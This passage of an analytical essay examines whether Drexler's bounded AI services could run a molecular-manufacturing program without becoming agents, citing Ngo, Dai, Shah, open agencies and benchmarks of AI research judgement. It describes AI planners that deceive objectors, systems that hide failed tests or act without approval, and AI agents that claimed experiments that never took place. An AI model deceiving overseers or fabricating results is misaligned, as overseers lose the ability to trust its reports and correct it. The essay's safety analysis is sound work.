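In his January 2025 essay *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler gives a general reply to arguments about bottlenecks. He argues that people notice obstacles more easily than the routes around them, and so underestimate how quickly AI will bring change. AI does not have to do a whole job as well as a person if developers can break the job into parts and automate most of them. New organisations built around AI can replace ones that refuse to adapt, and AI can help people design products that satisfy regulations from the start.

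His one molecular example, protein design, is a strong one. For decades, the obvious approach was to calculate from physics how a chain would fold. Machine learning avoided much of that calculation by finding patterns in known proteins. Researchers who judged the prospects only by the difficulty of the physics would have been too pessimistic.

The principle is strongest when an obstacle affects only one method and another method exists. Slow meetings, awkward software and the old method of protein design are obstacles of this kind. The principle is weaker when every method depends on the same missing fact, such as how often a new molecular tool damages the surface it is working on. AI might find a simpler experiment to measure this, or a design that tolerates a wide range of damage rates, but hope alone doesn't show that it always can.

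Drexler cites a Los Alamos study in which scientists worked with an OpenAI model for several days and reported "good to excellent" gains in productivity. This is modest evidence, because the scientists rated their own gains. Drexler says AI helps with imagination, analysis and the design of experiments, none of which shortens the experiments themselves.

Drexler also argues that automating 90 percent of a production system could multiply human effort by ten. This applies the arithmetic of Amdahl's law to labour instead of time. Ten times as much work per person would let a program try many more designs at once. But if the remaining 10 percent includes a six-month experiment that everything else depends on, the program still has to wait for it.

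Drexler's more specific answer to slow experiments is the molecular printer. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015), a presentation for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler wrote that programmable positioning "can enable fast experimental cycle times". A printer could reuse the same blocks for each new structure, and he told Open Philanthropy that researchers could test some new designs almost immediately.

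If that works, his prediction about later stages becomes much more plausible. In the ten-year example, making laboratory work ten times faster would cut it to less than six months and the whole project to 5.95 years, two-thirds of which would be design. Making design 100 times faster would then make the project three times faster, compared with 1.7 times when laboratory work is slow. But researchers have to build the first printer with the slow methods it is supposed to replace.

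The first premise is therefore partly true. Design was a serious obstacle to using proteins, and it could become the main obstacle again once researchers have fast, programmable ways to build and test. For the first printer and the first stiff machinery, experiments and the organisation to support them seem to limit progress at least as much as design does.

### When experiments are scarce

When designs are easy to generate, choosing which ones to test matters more. Suppose a service proposes 10,000 molecular arms and a laboratory can test one every 40 minutes, about the time the Oak Ridge system took to place each molecule. Testing them all would take more than nine months of nonstop work. Another 10,000 candidates would help very little, but choosing the right 20 to test could save most of a year.

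Some of that choice can remain a bounded task. If people have already decided to build an arm, a service can rank the candidates by how likely they are to pass, recommend 20 and stop. But the laboratory might learn more by measuring an uncertain reaction, testing a different kind of motor or giving up on arms. Those options do not share a specification, so an evaluator cannot simply score them against one another. Marblestone cites DNA origami as a serendipitous discovery that a centralised program might never have made. A service asked only to improve existing parts would probably not have looked for it.

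When experiments are the bottleneck, AI therefore becomes less valuable for solving subtasks and more valuable for directing research, where the case for bounded tools is less secure. Removing that bottleneck creates pressure to automate the choices that were supposed to stay with people. In the example where design runs 100 times faster and laboratory work ten times faster, decisions, funding and coordination take up three-quarters of the remaining time, so a manager who wanted to go faster would have little else left to automate.

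## Does joining narrow tools into one program create an agent?

Many of the decisions that slow an engineering program come from integration, which means making separately designed parts work together and changing their specifications when they conflict. Critics of Drexler's services model doubt that this work can be done as a set of bounded tasks. If they are right, a program that starts with only narrow tools could still end up needing an AI agent to handle integration.

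Put together, their points make an argument in five steps:

1. Subtasks interact, so a change to one part can make another part's specification wrong.
2. When two parts conflict, at least one specification has to change.
3. Choosing which one to change requires a view of the whole program's goal.
4. Conflicts keep appearing for months or years, so something has to hold that view and act on it all that time.
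5. Whatever does so is an agent.

### How one change spreads

The chemist's positioning arm shows how a single conflict can have far-reaching effects. Suppose the arm that passed the simulated test was designed in a diamond-like material, and the fabrication team reports that no existing machine can make it. The best available material is protein, but a protein arm of the same shape would have a stiffness of only 0.025 N/m, and the test requires at least 8.3 N/m.

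A structural design service can solve this by making the arm 4.3 times as wide. The answer is correct but probably useless. Protein machines need water, and the small, highly reactive carbon fragment that the arm was going to place would probably react with the water before it reached the surface.

So the chemistry has to change as well. A chemistry service proposes nanometre-wide building blocks like those in Drexler's molecular printer, which would survive in water. Their attachment sites are one nanometre apart, so the arm can stray four times as far before it misses, which cuts the required stiffness by a factor of 16, to 0.52 N/m. The arm now needs to be only 2.1 times as wide as the original, so the wider design takes up more space than necessary.

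Working in water also rules out cooling the factory to 77 K to steady the arm, because water freezes at 273 K. Cooling the new arm from 300 K to 273 K would lower its required stiffness by only 9 percent.

The factory's design changes next. An arm 2.1 times as wide takes up about 4.6 times the area, so the planned array holds fewer than a quarter as many arms. The array also needs channels for liquid where the old plan had a vacuum. Its products will be made of nanometre-sized blocks. These products cannot replace the diamond part the program set out to make, but they might serve in a machine that later makes diamond.

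The program therefore has an extra generation of machines to design, build and measure. If that takes three years, the diamond work is delayed by three years, and someone has to decide whether to fund the delay.

Each specialist gave a sensible answer, but none could have chosen this plan alone. A rival plan would keep the small carbon fragments and use a scanning-probe microscope to build the first stiff arm slowly, at low temperature. Choosing between the plans depends on the program's purpose, its remaining budget and which route looks more likely to work.

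Most conflicts need not go this far. Engineers prevent many of them by dividing up a tolerance in advance. For example, if an arm and the tool at its tip must have a combined stiffness of at least 8.3 N/m, requiring at least 16.7 N/m of each lets two teams work separately.

Grouping parts also reduces the number of conflicts people must handle. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could conflict. If engineers group the parts into ten modules of ten, and let modules meet only at standard interfaces, that leaves 450 pairs of parts within modules and 45 pairs of modules. If one pair in ten needs attention in each round of design, people face about 50 conflicts instead of 495.

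Such rules weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a change like the switch to protein breaks them. But the argument doesn't settle whether people or an AI would oversee the whole program. If people do, the program's agents are human, as Drexler wants. The objection threatens his position only if people can't oversee the program well enough and have to hand that job to an AI.

### Ngo's overseer

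Richard Ngo thinks that many complex tasks do not split cleanly into parts. His example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* is writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He does not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

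Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have modules, but doubts that people can specify what each one does and how they connect without falling far behind systems that learn their own structure. People may not be clever enough to understand the best arrangements. He also warns against defining "service" too broadly. If any useful computation counted, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the combination would still have all the usual safety problems.

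Molecular machinery suits Drexler's approach better than essay-writing does, because its parts meet at surfaces where designers can specify positions, forces and types of bond. The choice between the protein plan and the microscope plan is much more like Ngo's essay, because it depends on a general impression of many experiments, and that impression changes as results come in.

Ngo expects that combining even good modules for new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. He imagines an overseer, a service that developers train to combine the others for any task. It would need superhuman planning ability, and would probably have to work on tasks of unlimited length, so that it could carry out complex plans and monitor them. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them.

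Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer itself into bounded services. If so, he says, their real disagreement is about how well such an arrangement could compete with a unified system. An APM program would need less than Ngo's overseer provides, since it has one subject and a known set of tools. But it would still run over a long timescale, so a person or a system would have to remember, three years later, why the program switched to protein.

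### Could someone simply connect the services?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a summary of Drexler's report. In a comment on the summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't make an AGI "by cobbling together a bunch of AI services" as soon as that became possible. Drexler expected defenders to have time to prepare before anyone built a dangerous AGI, but Dai could not see where that time would come from.

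Shah answered with an example of two services, one that works for an hour and returns a plan, and another that takes an unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Together they could do almost anything, but each has a bounded task, so Shah did not expect the pair to seek things useful for nearly any long-term goal, such as gaining resources or stopping people from interfering.

Dai replied that a planner asked to cure cancer might still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who would object. Shah conceded that he had put it wrongly, and said the dangerous aims would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to find and correct, though he had trouble explaining why.

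Dai's argument is stronger. A planner that stops after an hour is bounded, but a program can remove that bound by calling it every hour with the same goal and a record of progress. If the second service carries out each step without asking anyone, the two services together choose their own steps over time in pursuit of a goal. As Shah also pointed out, dividing the work still produces a written plan that people can read before anything happens, though this protects them only if somebody reads it and has the power to reject it.

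Shah agreed with Dai that how hard it would be to build an AGI from services was an important point of dispute, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle it. He also had his own doubt about the services model, because he expected that a single system trained on the final result, with enough data and computing power, would outperform a structured collection of services at any particular task.

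Drexler replied by e-mail, and Shah posted parts of the exchange with his permission. Drexler argued that developers have no simple way to train one system on a broad set of tasks all at once, because the tasks have many different final results. He also expected few direct links between skills as different as organic synthesis and celestial mechanics. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited.

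Drexler's example is too easy a case for judging an APM program, because organic synthesis has little to do with the motion of planets. An APM program combines skills that do interact, such as organic synthesis and the engineering of a molecular arm, where the arm's stiffness, temperature and surroundings matter a great deal to the chemistry.

The lack of data helps Drexler's case more, because training a system on the final results of whole APM programs would require many finished programs, and there are none. Shah later wrote that he expected structured approaches to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, with integrated systems gradually replacing them. By that account, an APM program would probably start as a collection of tools, even if an integrated system later replaced them.

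### Three things that "agency" can mean

Part of this dispute comes from using one word for three different things.

An AI system may take many steps, as the automated microscope at Oak Ridge did, while still working on a single pattern that people had chosen.

A system may also hold a goal across tasks. When it moves from the structural work to the chemistry, it still aims to produce a working arm and chooses the chemistry to serve that goal.

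Finally, a system may act outside its assignment. It might use computing time or order materials without approval, or hide a failed test so that the project continues.

Integration takes many steps, and the goal has to persist across tasks. If each service had finished its work without recording what it was for, nobody could have traced the switch to protein through the rest of the program. But a written plan can record the goal, with people deciding when to change it and services reading the relevant part at the start of each task. Nothing in the arm example required any system to act outside its assignment.

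The objection therefore shows that a program needs a lasting goal and someone or something to apply it, but not that joining tools together produces a system that ignores its limits.

These properties are still connected. A service with an hour to thicken an arm gains nothing from next year's budget. A system with three years to deliver a working factory could gain a lot from that budget and would have more chances to get it. A lasting goal makes overstepping useful to an AI, though it does not make the AI overstep. Ngo's overseer is worrying because it would combine a long-term goal with broad knowledge and control over other services.

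### Many services and one goal

Drexler's most technical reply is to the claim that a collection of capable AI systems would amount to a single agent. The claim draws on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function.

Drexler points out that these conditions are easy for a single service to meet. A system that acts only once cannot be inconsistent, however much it knows. A group of rational agents may not meet them, because there is no standard way to add up the agents' utilities, and the agents can reach outcomes that are worse for all of them. Services can also compete for a task or criticise one another's work. A client can ask one service about a rival's proposal, which isn't possible if both are really a single agent.

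A simple case shows how consistent parts can make an inconsistent whole. Suppose three evaluators rank arms A, B and C:

| Evaluator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | A | B | C |
| Ease of manufacture | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

If the majority decides, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function can describe those preferences, although each evaluator has one.

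This disproves the idea that rational parts always form a rational whole, but it supports Drexler's argument less when the tools are joined into one program. A program with these preferences would keep replacing one arm with another and never finish, so someone has to break the cycle, perhaps by giving stiffness more weight than speed. The better a program integrates its parts, the more consistent its choices become, and the more it resembles a single agent from the outside. Drexler's argument then depends on who sets the weights. If people write them into the specification, the services only have to apply them.

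Drexler warned in 2015 that harmless specialists can combine into something with extraordinarily broad abilities, as they do in brains, engineering teams, market economies and complex software. The warning also applies to joining narrow tools into one program, so researchers would have to study the whole arrangement as well as its parts. Drexler also noted that dividing a task into subtasks is itself a specialty. A component with that job would have access to more of the program than the other components.

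By 2019 he accepted that services could combine to reproduce even the behaviour of a unified AGI. He expected unintended and harmful interactions between services to be routine, and he took the accidental emergence of agents seriously because evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler ones. He called for research into designs that are stable, reliable and transparent, and for research that treats the same systems as possible agents and studies how agent-like behaviour might arise.

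An APM program could run into this problem even if nobody built an overseer. For example, a budgeting service might give more computing time to whichever design service gets the most proposals accepted. Over many rounds, the services that are best at winning approval would get a growing share, even if their designs were no better. The program would behave as if it were trying to gain resources for them, although no component had that goal.

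According to Ngo, Drexler also agreed that it would be dangerous for narrow systems to merge into one that makes its own decisions and pursues an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler considered this more relevant than other threats. Competition could push developers towards such a system even if integration did not require one.

### Organisations without a single mind

Drexler's comparison with large organisations also addresses the objection. Running a chemical plant takes organic chemists, mechanical engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers. Someone has to coordinate them, but Drexler argues that the coordinator's knowledge overlaps only a little with theirs.

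His example from AI is a translation system with thousands of small networks. A managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to several of them. During training, the networks specialised in different features of language without anyone assigning the roles. The managing component is useful without being an expert translator.

He suggests that larger collections of services could work in a similar way. Developers would represent tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, with each task near the services that suit it. Finding the right service would then mean finding the points nearest the task, and existing algorithms can search more than ten million points in milliseconds.

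For the arm, such a search could quickly find a tool to recalculate the stiffness or suggest a reaction that works in water. It could not decide whether to change the material, the site spacing or the final product, because that is not a matching problem. Drexler says that a comprehensive set of services would include one that coordinates the others. His model therefore includes this job, but calling it a service does not show that it is bounded.

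The comparison with organisations is also limited because, although human organisations coordinate without a single controlling mind, the people in them notice problems outside their own jobs. An engineer who hears at lunch that the chemists have switched to water may realise that the cooling system is now pointless and tell someone. A service given only its own specification will keep improving the cooling system. Somebody must either design the exchange of information in advance or give some component enough scope to detect such problems.

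### Open agencies and role architectures

In 2023, Drexler gave a more concrete answer, which he calls the open agency model. It divides planning and action into separate roles, much like the large organisation in his later essays. Generative models propose plans, other models criticise them, and people choose one. Task-focused agents then carry it out in small steps under independent monitoring. A unitary agent, by contrast, sets its own plans and carries them out, possibly without revealing them.

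Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task with fast decisions, such as driving. He intends open agencies for long jobs that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. An APM program fits that description well.

In the arm example, the planners might propose three responses to the missing material: blocks and a protein arm, a much wider protein arm with a different small-molecule reaction, or the microscope route. One critic checks whether each reaction would survive in water, and another estimates the delay. The managers choose the blocks and protein arm. One agent orders the genes for the new proteins within a fixed budget, and another arranges the stiffness tests. If the first arms are too soft, the monitors report it and the managers reconsider.

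This arrangement addresses the part of the objection about months of work. The goal lasts for the whole program, but no AI system has to keep it throughout. Each planner receives the goal as part of a request and finishes by returning a plan.

He soon extended the idea to what he calls role architectures, which would use large language models that usually do roughly what people want but sometimes make serious mistakes. These systems should therefore not rely too heavily on any single proposal, evaluation or action. By default, a model would start each task without memories of earlier ones. Where a program does need a lasting memory, such as a catalogue of designs, people should be able to inspect its contents.

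Drexler argues that dividing work into roles is worthwhile even when one model could do all of it, because giving the model a different prompt for each role is easy and keeps the work transparent. The model can even help design the arrangement. His proposal limits what each system is asked and allowed to do, but the system itself may know a great deal, so the proposal does not depend on narrow AI in the usual sense.

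Using one model everywhere makes the checks less independent. Suppose each critic misses 10 percent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, three critics together will miss one flaw in 1,000. But if the underlying model cannot detect 5 percent of serious flaws, all its copies will miss them, and adding critics will never bring the miss rate below 5 percent. Drexler recommends critics with different knowledge, abilities and roles, and no memory of past dealings with the planners. For an APM program, physical experiments would be an even better check, because they do not share the model's mistakes.

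People also have to understand what they are approving. Drexler would accept unreadable messages between models that generate and test designs, since natural language is a poor medium for much engineering even among people. But plans must at least be clear to the systems that carry them out, and people should reject any plan that is poorly explained. In the arm example, nobody needs to follow every stiffness calculation, but the managers must be able to see that choosing protein means giving up the diamond product for now.

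Open agencies are a response to the claim that integration requires a single AI agent. People still have the demanding job of choosing among well-presented plans, and a poor choice can waste years. The roles must also be separate in practice, because if managers approve every plan automatically, the planners, critics and executors form the same kind of loop that worried Dai.

### The Virtual Lab

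*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of a general language model as coordinator in protein design. A team of AI agents running on GPT-4o had to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19.

One agent played the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory. It led agents with expertise in immunology, machine learning and computational biology through written meetings, and another agent criticised their work. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones.

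The agents built their design process around three specialist programs. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, helped choose mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. A weighted score combined the three results, which is a simple way to resolve conflicts between them.

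The process produced 92 designs for laboratory testing. Two bound better to the JN.1 or KP.3 variants than the nanobodies they came from, while still binding strongly to the original virus's spike protein. People chose the problem, set the meeting agendas, gave the agents high-level feedback and carried out the laboratory work.

The project supports the critics in one important respect. A general model with broad scientific knowledge chose the specialist tools and worked out how to connect them, whereas people had connected the programs at Oak Ridge. The agents also took many steps and pursued the project's aim across meetings. But the arrangement resembles an open agency too, with separate agents proposing and criticising, and people involved between the stages. The agents produced useful designs without needing to act outside their assignment.

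This was a fairly easy test of integration. The 92 nanobodies were separate candidates, so none had to fit together with another. The laboratory tests came after the design work, and the agents did not have to rebuild the plan around a failed material or reaction. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026, so its performance is weak evidence of how much of this work a current model could take over.

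In a harder test, researchers would ask a coordinating model to design a small machine with ten moving parts, then tell it after the first experiments that one of the materials will not work. They could record which specifications the model proposed to change, which changes people rejected, and whether those rejections improved the machine. If people nearly always approved the model's choices, and got worse results when they overruled it, the fourth premise of Drexler's position would still be formally true, but human direction would add very little to the engineering.

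## Does directing the research require broad knowledge of the world?

Someone directing research has to choose among finished plans, but also decide which problems to work on, which experiments to run and when to abandon an approach. These decisions take a good deal of knowledge from outside chemistry, such as what an experiment costs, which laboratories do careful work and how long the funder will wait. A critic of bounded AI tools could therefore argue that an AI able to direct an APM program would need broad knowledge of the world, and that this knowledge would make it dangerous.

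Drexler has made two claims, either of which could be true without the other. In 2015, he proposed keeping each system's knowledge narrow. By 2019, he was arguing that a system can know a great deal and still be safe, as long as its task is narrow.

### Teaching an AI only what it needs

The 2015 method uses three controls to limit what an AI knows. Distillation limits what the AI starts with by reducing it to the shortest program that can still learn. Knowledge metering limits what developers then teach it. Restarting the AI from the same saved state before each task limits what it keeps from earlier tasks.

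Distillation can remove so much because most knowledge cannot be worked out from first principles. Nobody can deduce whether people call water "water" or "agua". Drexler makes the same point about chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. A distilled learner would keep something like mathematics, logic, statistics and the theory of computing. It should contain no plans for acting in the world, because a specific plan needs specific facts.

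Developers would turn this learner into a designer of molecular arms by giving it general exercises in learning, then teaching it quantum mechanics, bond strengths and the mechanics of small structures. They could audit the lessons even if they could not read the system's internals. A second distillation could then remove its ability to learn anything new. The system would receive specifications and return designs in a fixed technical format, with no channel for conversation.

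Drexler lists 43 academic disciplines from Wikipedia to illustrate how widely tasks differ in the knowledge they need. An arm designer could probably manage with eight: the five formal sciences, physics, chemistry and engineering. It would have no use for politics, psychology, law or business.

A system may still infer things that nobody taught it. Drexler thinks developers can sometimes set clear bounds on what a system can infer, but he concedes that these bounds are very hard to judge once it has samples of everyday knowledge about the world. In 2019, he considered a worst case in which a superintelligence infers a great deal from almost nothing. He argued that such a system would also infer that differently designed systems were checking its answers, which would make deception risky.

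The designer can also learn something about the laboratory from the tasks it receives, such as a request for an arm that works at 4 kelvin, fits a certain microscope and is due in March. Restarting the designer prevents it from accumulating such clues over hundreds of requests.

An AI that directs research has to accumulate information, such as that a reaction failed twice last spring or that one laboratory's measurements tend to run high. People could keep these facts in a project log and give it to the AI at each restart, which would let them read and correct the information it relies on. But after three years the log would also cover budgets, staff changes and disagreements. People could filter it, but deciding which parts matter for the next experiment is itself part of directing the research.

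### Decisions that need more than science

Many of the decisions in an APM program need only scientific knowledge, as these examples show.

| Decision | Scientific knowledge | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 10,000 arms to test first | Mechanics and chemistry | None |
| How many trials will show whether a new tool is better | Statistics | None |
| Whether the tool or the surface caused a failed transfer | Surface chemistry | None |
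| Which reaction to try in water | Chemistry | None |
| Which experiment gets the microscope this month | What each could reveal | Costs and staff time |
| Which laboratory should build the motor | What the motor must do | People's skill and reliability |
| Whether to grow a newly modified bacterium | Biology | Safety law |
| Whether to publish a design | What the design makes possible | Patents, rivals and security |
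| Whether to drop the protein route | Each route's chance of working | Money, deadlines and the funder's patience |
| What the first product should be | What the machines could make | What people want and will pay for |

People can sometimes reduce the other knowledge to a few numbers. If one experiment has a 40 percent chance of answering a question and takes ten days, and another has a 15 percent chance and takes two, a scheduling service can calculate that the first averages 4 percentage points per day and the second 7.5. This calculation doesn't require information about why microscope time is scarce.

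Dropping a route is harder to reduce in this way. A program might have three years of funding left and enough money to pursue only one route. Its scientists give the protein route a 60 percent chance of success in four years and the microscope route a 25 percent chance in two. The protein route will fail unless the funder pays for a fourth year. If the probability that the funder pays is *p*, the protein route's overall chance is 0.6*p*, which is higher than 25 percent only if *p* is above about 42 percent.

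The choice now depends on a fact about the funder. A manager could estimate *p* and give the AI only that number. An AI that made the estimate itself would need to know about the funder's finances, priorities and past decisions. The same knowledge would help it change the funder's mind, if its task were to get the program finished.

Narrow knowledge would therefore be enough for a service that ranks arms or plans trials, but an AI that made the whole decision about the protein route would need to understand people and money.

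### The translation argument

In the 2019 report, Drexler accepts that some tasks need broad knowledge, but argues that this need not make them unsafe. He uses machine translation as an example. A very good translation system has to understand human motives, sports, cultural references and technical subjects, but its task is still only to translate.

Drexler cites a Google system that learned to translate 12 language pairs with a network no larger than the one for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside the network whatever their language, so the system seemed to represent meaning partly independently of language. He expected future translators to have specialist modules with overlapping knowledge. A module for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from knowledge of mathematics, and one for translating histories of chemistry from knowledge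 of both chemistry and history. Developers would choose the divisions to improve performance, without trying to limit any module's knowledge.

In this argument, Drexler no longer requires every AI system to have narrow knowledge and relies on narrow tasks instead. He still regards limiting an AI's knowledge as one way to restrict it.

Drexler also thinks broad knowledge can make AI safer. A model trained on news, history, law and fiction could predict which parts of a plan people would object to. A research director that knew nothing about the law could not warn anyone that an experiment was illegal. Drexler notes that such predictions work better for a plan's intended effects than for its accidental ones. He also warns that similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to pursue an open-ended goal, such as maximising profit without constraint.

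### How research differs from translation

In research, each result helps determine the next question, so a mistake changes what the program goes on to study. If an AI wrongly drops the protein route, nobody will run the experiments that could have exposed its error. A translator, by contrast, works through a fixed text supplied by the client, so a mistake on page 10 doesn't change page 11 of the original.

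Developers can also compare machine translations with millions of good human ones, but they have no such standard for a decision to change research routes. The outcome may take years to appear, and even then nobody learns how the other route would have turned out.

People can make directing research more like translation by asking smaller questions. For example, they could give an AI the project log and the remaining budget, and ask it to recommend three experiments to find out why carbon transfers fail. The task ends when the AI answers, and people decide what to ask next.

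Drexler would limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. One of his examples is a system that studies cancer biology by performing experiments in particular laboratories. These limits are useful, but a system could stay within its limits on laboratories and money and still choose every question it studied.

Restricting the AI to tasks that turn one text into another isn't enough of a limit either, because a request to read the log and write orders for the next three years also fits that description. It matters more how much work a single answer commits the program to, and whether a person sets the next question. Drexler himself calls the range of tasks that could follow the translation model "an open question".

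How developers score a director also affects how safe its knowledge is. A director rewarded for completed programs would have the same reason to persuade people as the adviser in Drexler's 2019 report. Developers could instead reward it for correctly predicting the results of experiments, but people would have to choose the experiments, because the director could otherwise earn a high score by proposing ones with obvious results.

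### General models in specialist roles

Since 2019, AI development has moved further from keeping knowledge narrow. Developers now often train one large general model, called a foundation model, and adapt it to particular jobs, because this is much cheaper than training a separate model for each. If training a capable model costs $500 million and each adaptation costs $1 million, a general model with 30 specialised versions costs $530 million. Training 30 models of that size separately would cost $15 billion.

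The 2015 method therefore takes more work. To direct research with a system that knows only science, developers would have to build one instead of using the capable models that already exist. Specialised programs are still the natural choice for predicting a protein's shape, since they can learn from data on proteins and don't need broad knowledge of the world. But developers are more likely to choose a general model to coordinate such programs, as in the Virtual Lab.

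Pressure to cut running costs tends to remove broad knowledge from routine tools but not from the system that helps direct the research. A research program that screens a million designs a week can save money by compressing its screening model until it can do little else. Narrowing the model it consults once a month about which route to pursue would save almost nothing and would lose knowledge that might be useful.

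In 2023, Drexler argued that broad knowledge makes specialisation easier. He also pointed out that language models had gained such knowledge with little or no learning through action in the world, and that a model can work without continuing to learn. He accepted that extra training and instructions are an imperfect way to keep a model to its task. The safety of a program that uses such a model has to come from the model's instructions, its permissions and the people who check its work.

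### How well AI chooses experiments

Some of the best current evidence on AI research judgement comes from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results once someone has set the problem. It used eight new problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI, the same one throughout, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same limits and the same coding AI. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

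The main measure compares how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, which is like getting the result of a 40-hour attempt in about 17 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between problems. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

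This arrangement is close to what Drexler wants. People set the aim, the score and the budget, and the AI chose experiments within those limits. The AI also didn't need to carry out the experiments itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts when it worked through the coding AI and 0.80 times as efficient when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

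Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems to test what happens when progress is harder to measure, but they did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving. With the scoring hidden, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although four problems are too few to rule out chance and the experts had not faced this harder version. They also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no entirely new component. The human submissions contained none either, so this does not show that people were more inventive.

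### Choosing problems and recognising findings

Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent for agreement with experienced researchers, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, so 60 percent is not far above what luck could produce.

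*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Judging research may not require broad knowledge. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on journals' publication decisions. These models judged research pitches in management better than leading general models, which barely beat chance. An APM program might train a similar adviser, but journal decisions would teach it which work gets published, and no one has a record of which research choices lead to a working nanofactory.

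Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own employees' work, and none met its standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in an AI that compares research plans.

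In an earlier round, the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, made in a pilot experiment testing other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A chemist might similarly mistake the effect of a leaking pump for a property of the molecule being studied.

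Fabricated results are a further problem. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder, describes a test of nine AI agents on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements. An integrity check rejected 114 of them, and several agents claimed to have run experiments that never took place. An APM program would therefore need records that come straight from its instruments and that the AI directing the work could not edit.

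These models already have far broader knowledge than any human scientist, but broad knowledge does not by itself produce good judgement. To avoid its mistake, GPT-6 Astra needed to consider that its own setup might be faulty, which did not require knowing more about people or politics. Some decisions about research do require broad knowledge.

### From computer experiments to chemistry

Jaffe and Sherburn's results are most likely to carry over to laboratory work with a fixed aim, quick experiments and a clear score, such as choosing which enzyme variants to test or adjusting the voltage on a microscope tip. Building the first molecular printer is much less like their problems because it has no clear score.

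Scoring a submission in their tests usually took less than ten minutes, with little random variation. A laboratory that has to order a gene, make the protein and measure its performance may wait weeks for a less certain result.

That uncertainty matters because models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

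This habit could lead to mistakes in mechanosynthesis. If a modified version of CBN Nano Technologies' carbon-placing tool had the same 93 percent success rate as the original, it would still succeed in all of its first 20 attempts about 23 percent of the time. A director who took those 20 successes as proof of an improvement would then adopt a tool that was no better.

An AI directing chemists would also depend on what they chose to report. The coding AI could automatically record the details of every computer run, but a chemist may not think to mention that a solution turned cloudy or that someone bumped the table. The AI would need to understand how laboratories work to ask about such things, so some broad knowledge would help even with decisions that seem purely scientific.

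Because chemistry is slow, choosing experiments well also matters more. If an expert needed 40 two-week rounds to solve a problem, the work would take about 18 months. An AI that was 2.3 times as efficient would need about 17 rounds and finish roughly 45 weeks sooner. The time saved in a real laboratory could be much smaller, and it would matter little if the program had chosen the wrong problem.

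## Would people keep directing the work if agents were faster?

Even if bounded tools can do everything an APM program needs, its managers might prefer an agent. They will face deadlines, costs and rivals, and an agent that never waits for approval may finish first. The fifth premise in the case for bounded tools is that people will have reason to keep directing the work themselves. Whether that holds depends on how strong the pressure to use agents is.

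### Two advantages for agents

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs. In Gwern's terms, a tool AI only supplies information and leaves people to approve and carry out any action, while an agent AI acts on its own.

Agents have an advantage because they can act, and people want results more than advice. Human oversight also slows the work down. Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that if a human overseer takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. As the software improves, its owners gain more by removing the overseer, even if the agent that takes over is worse in some other respect.

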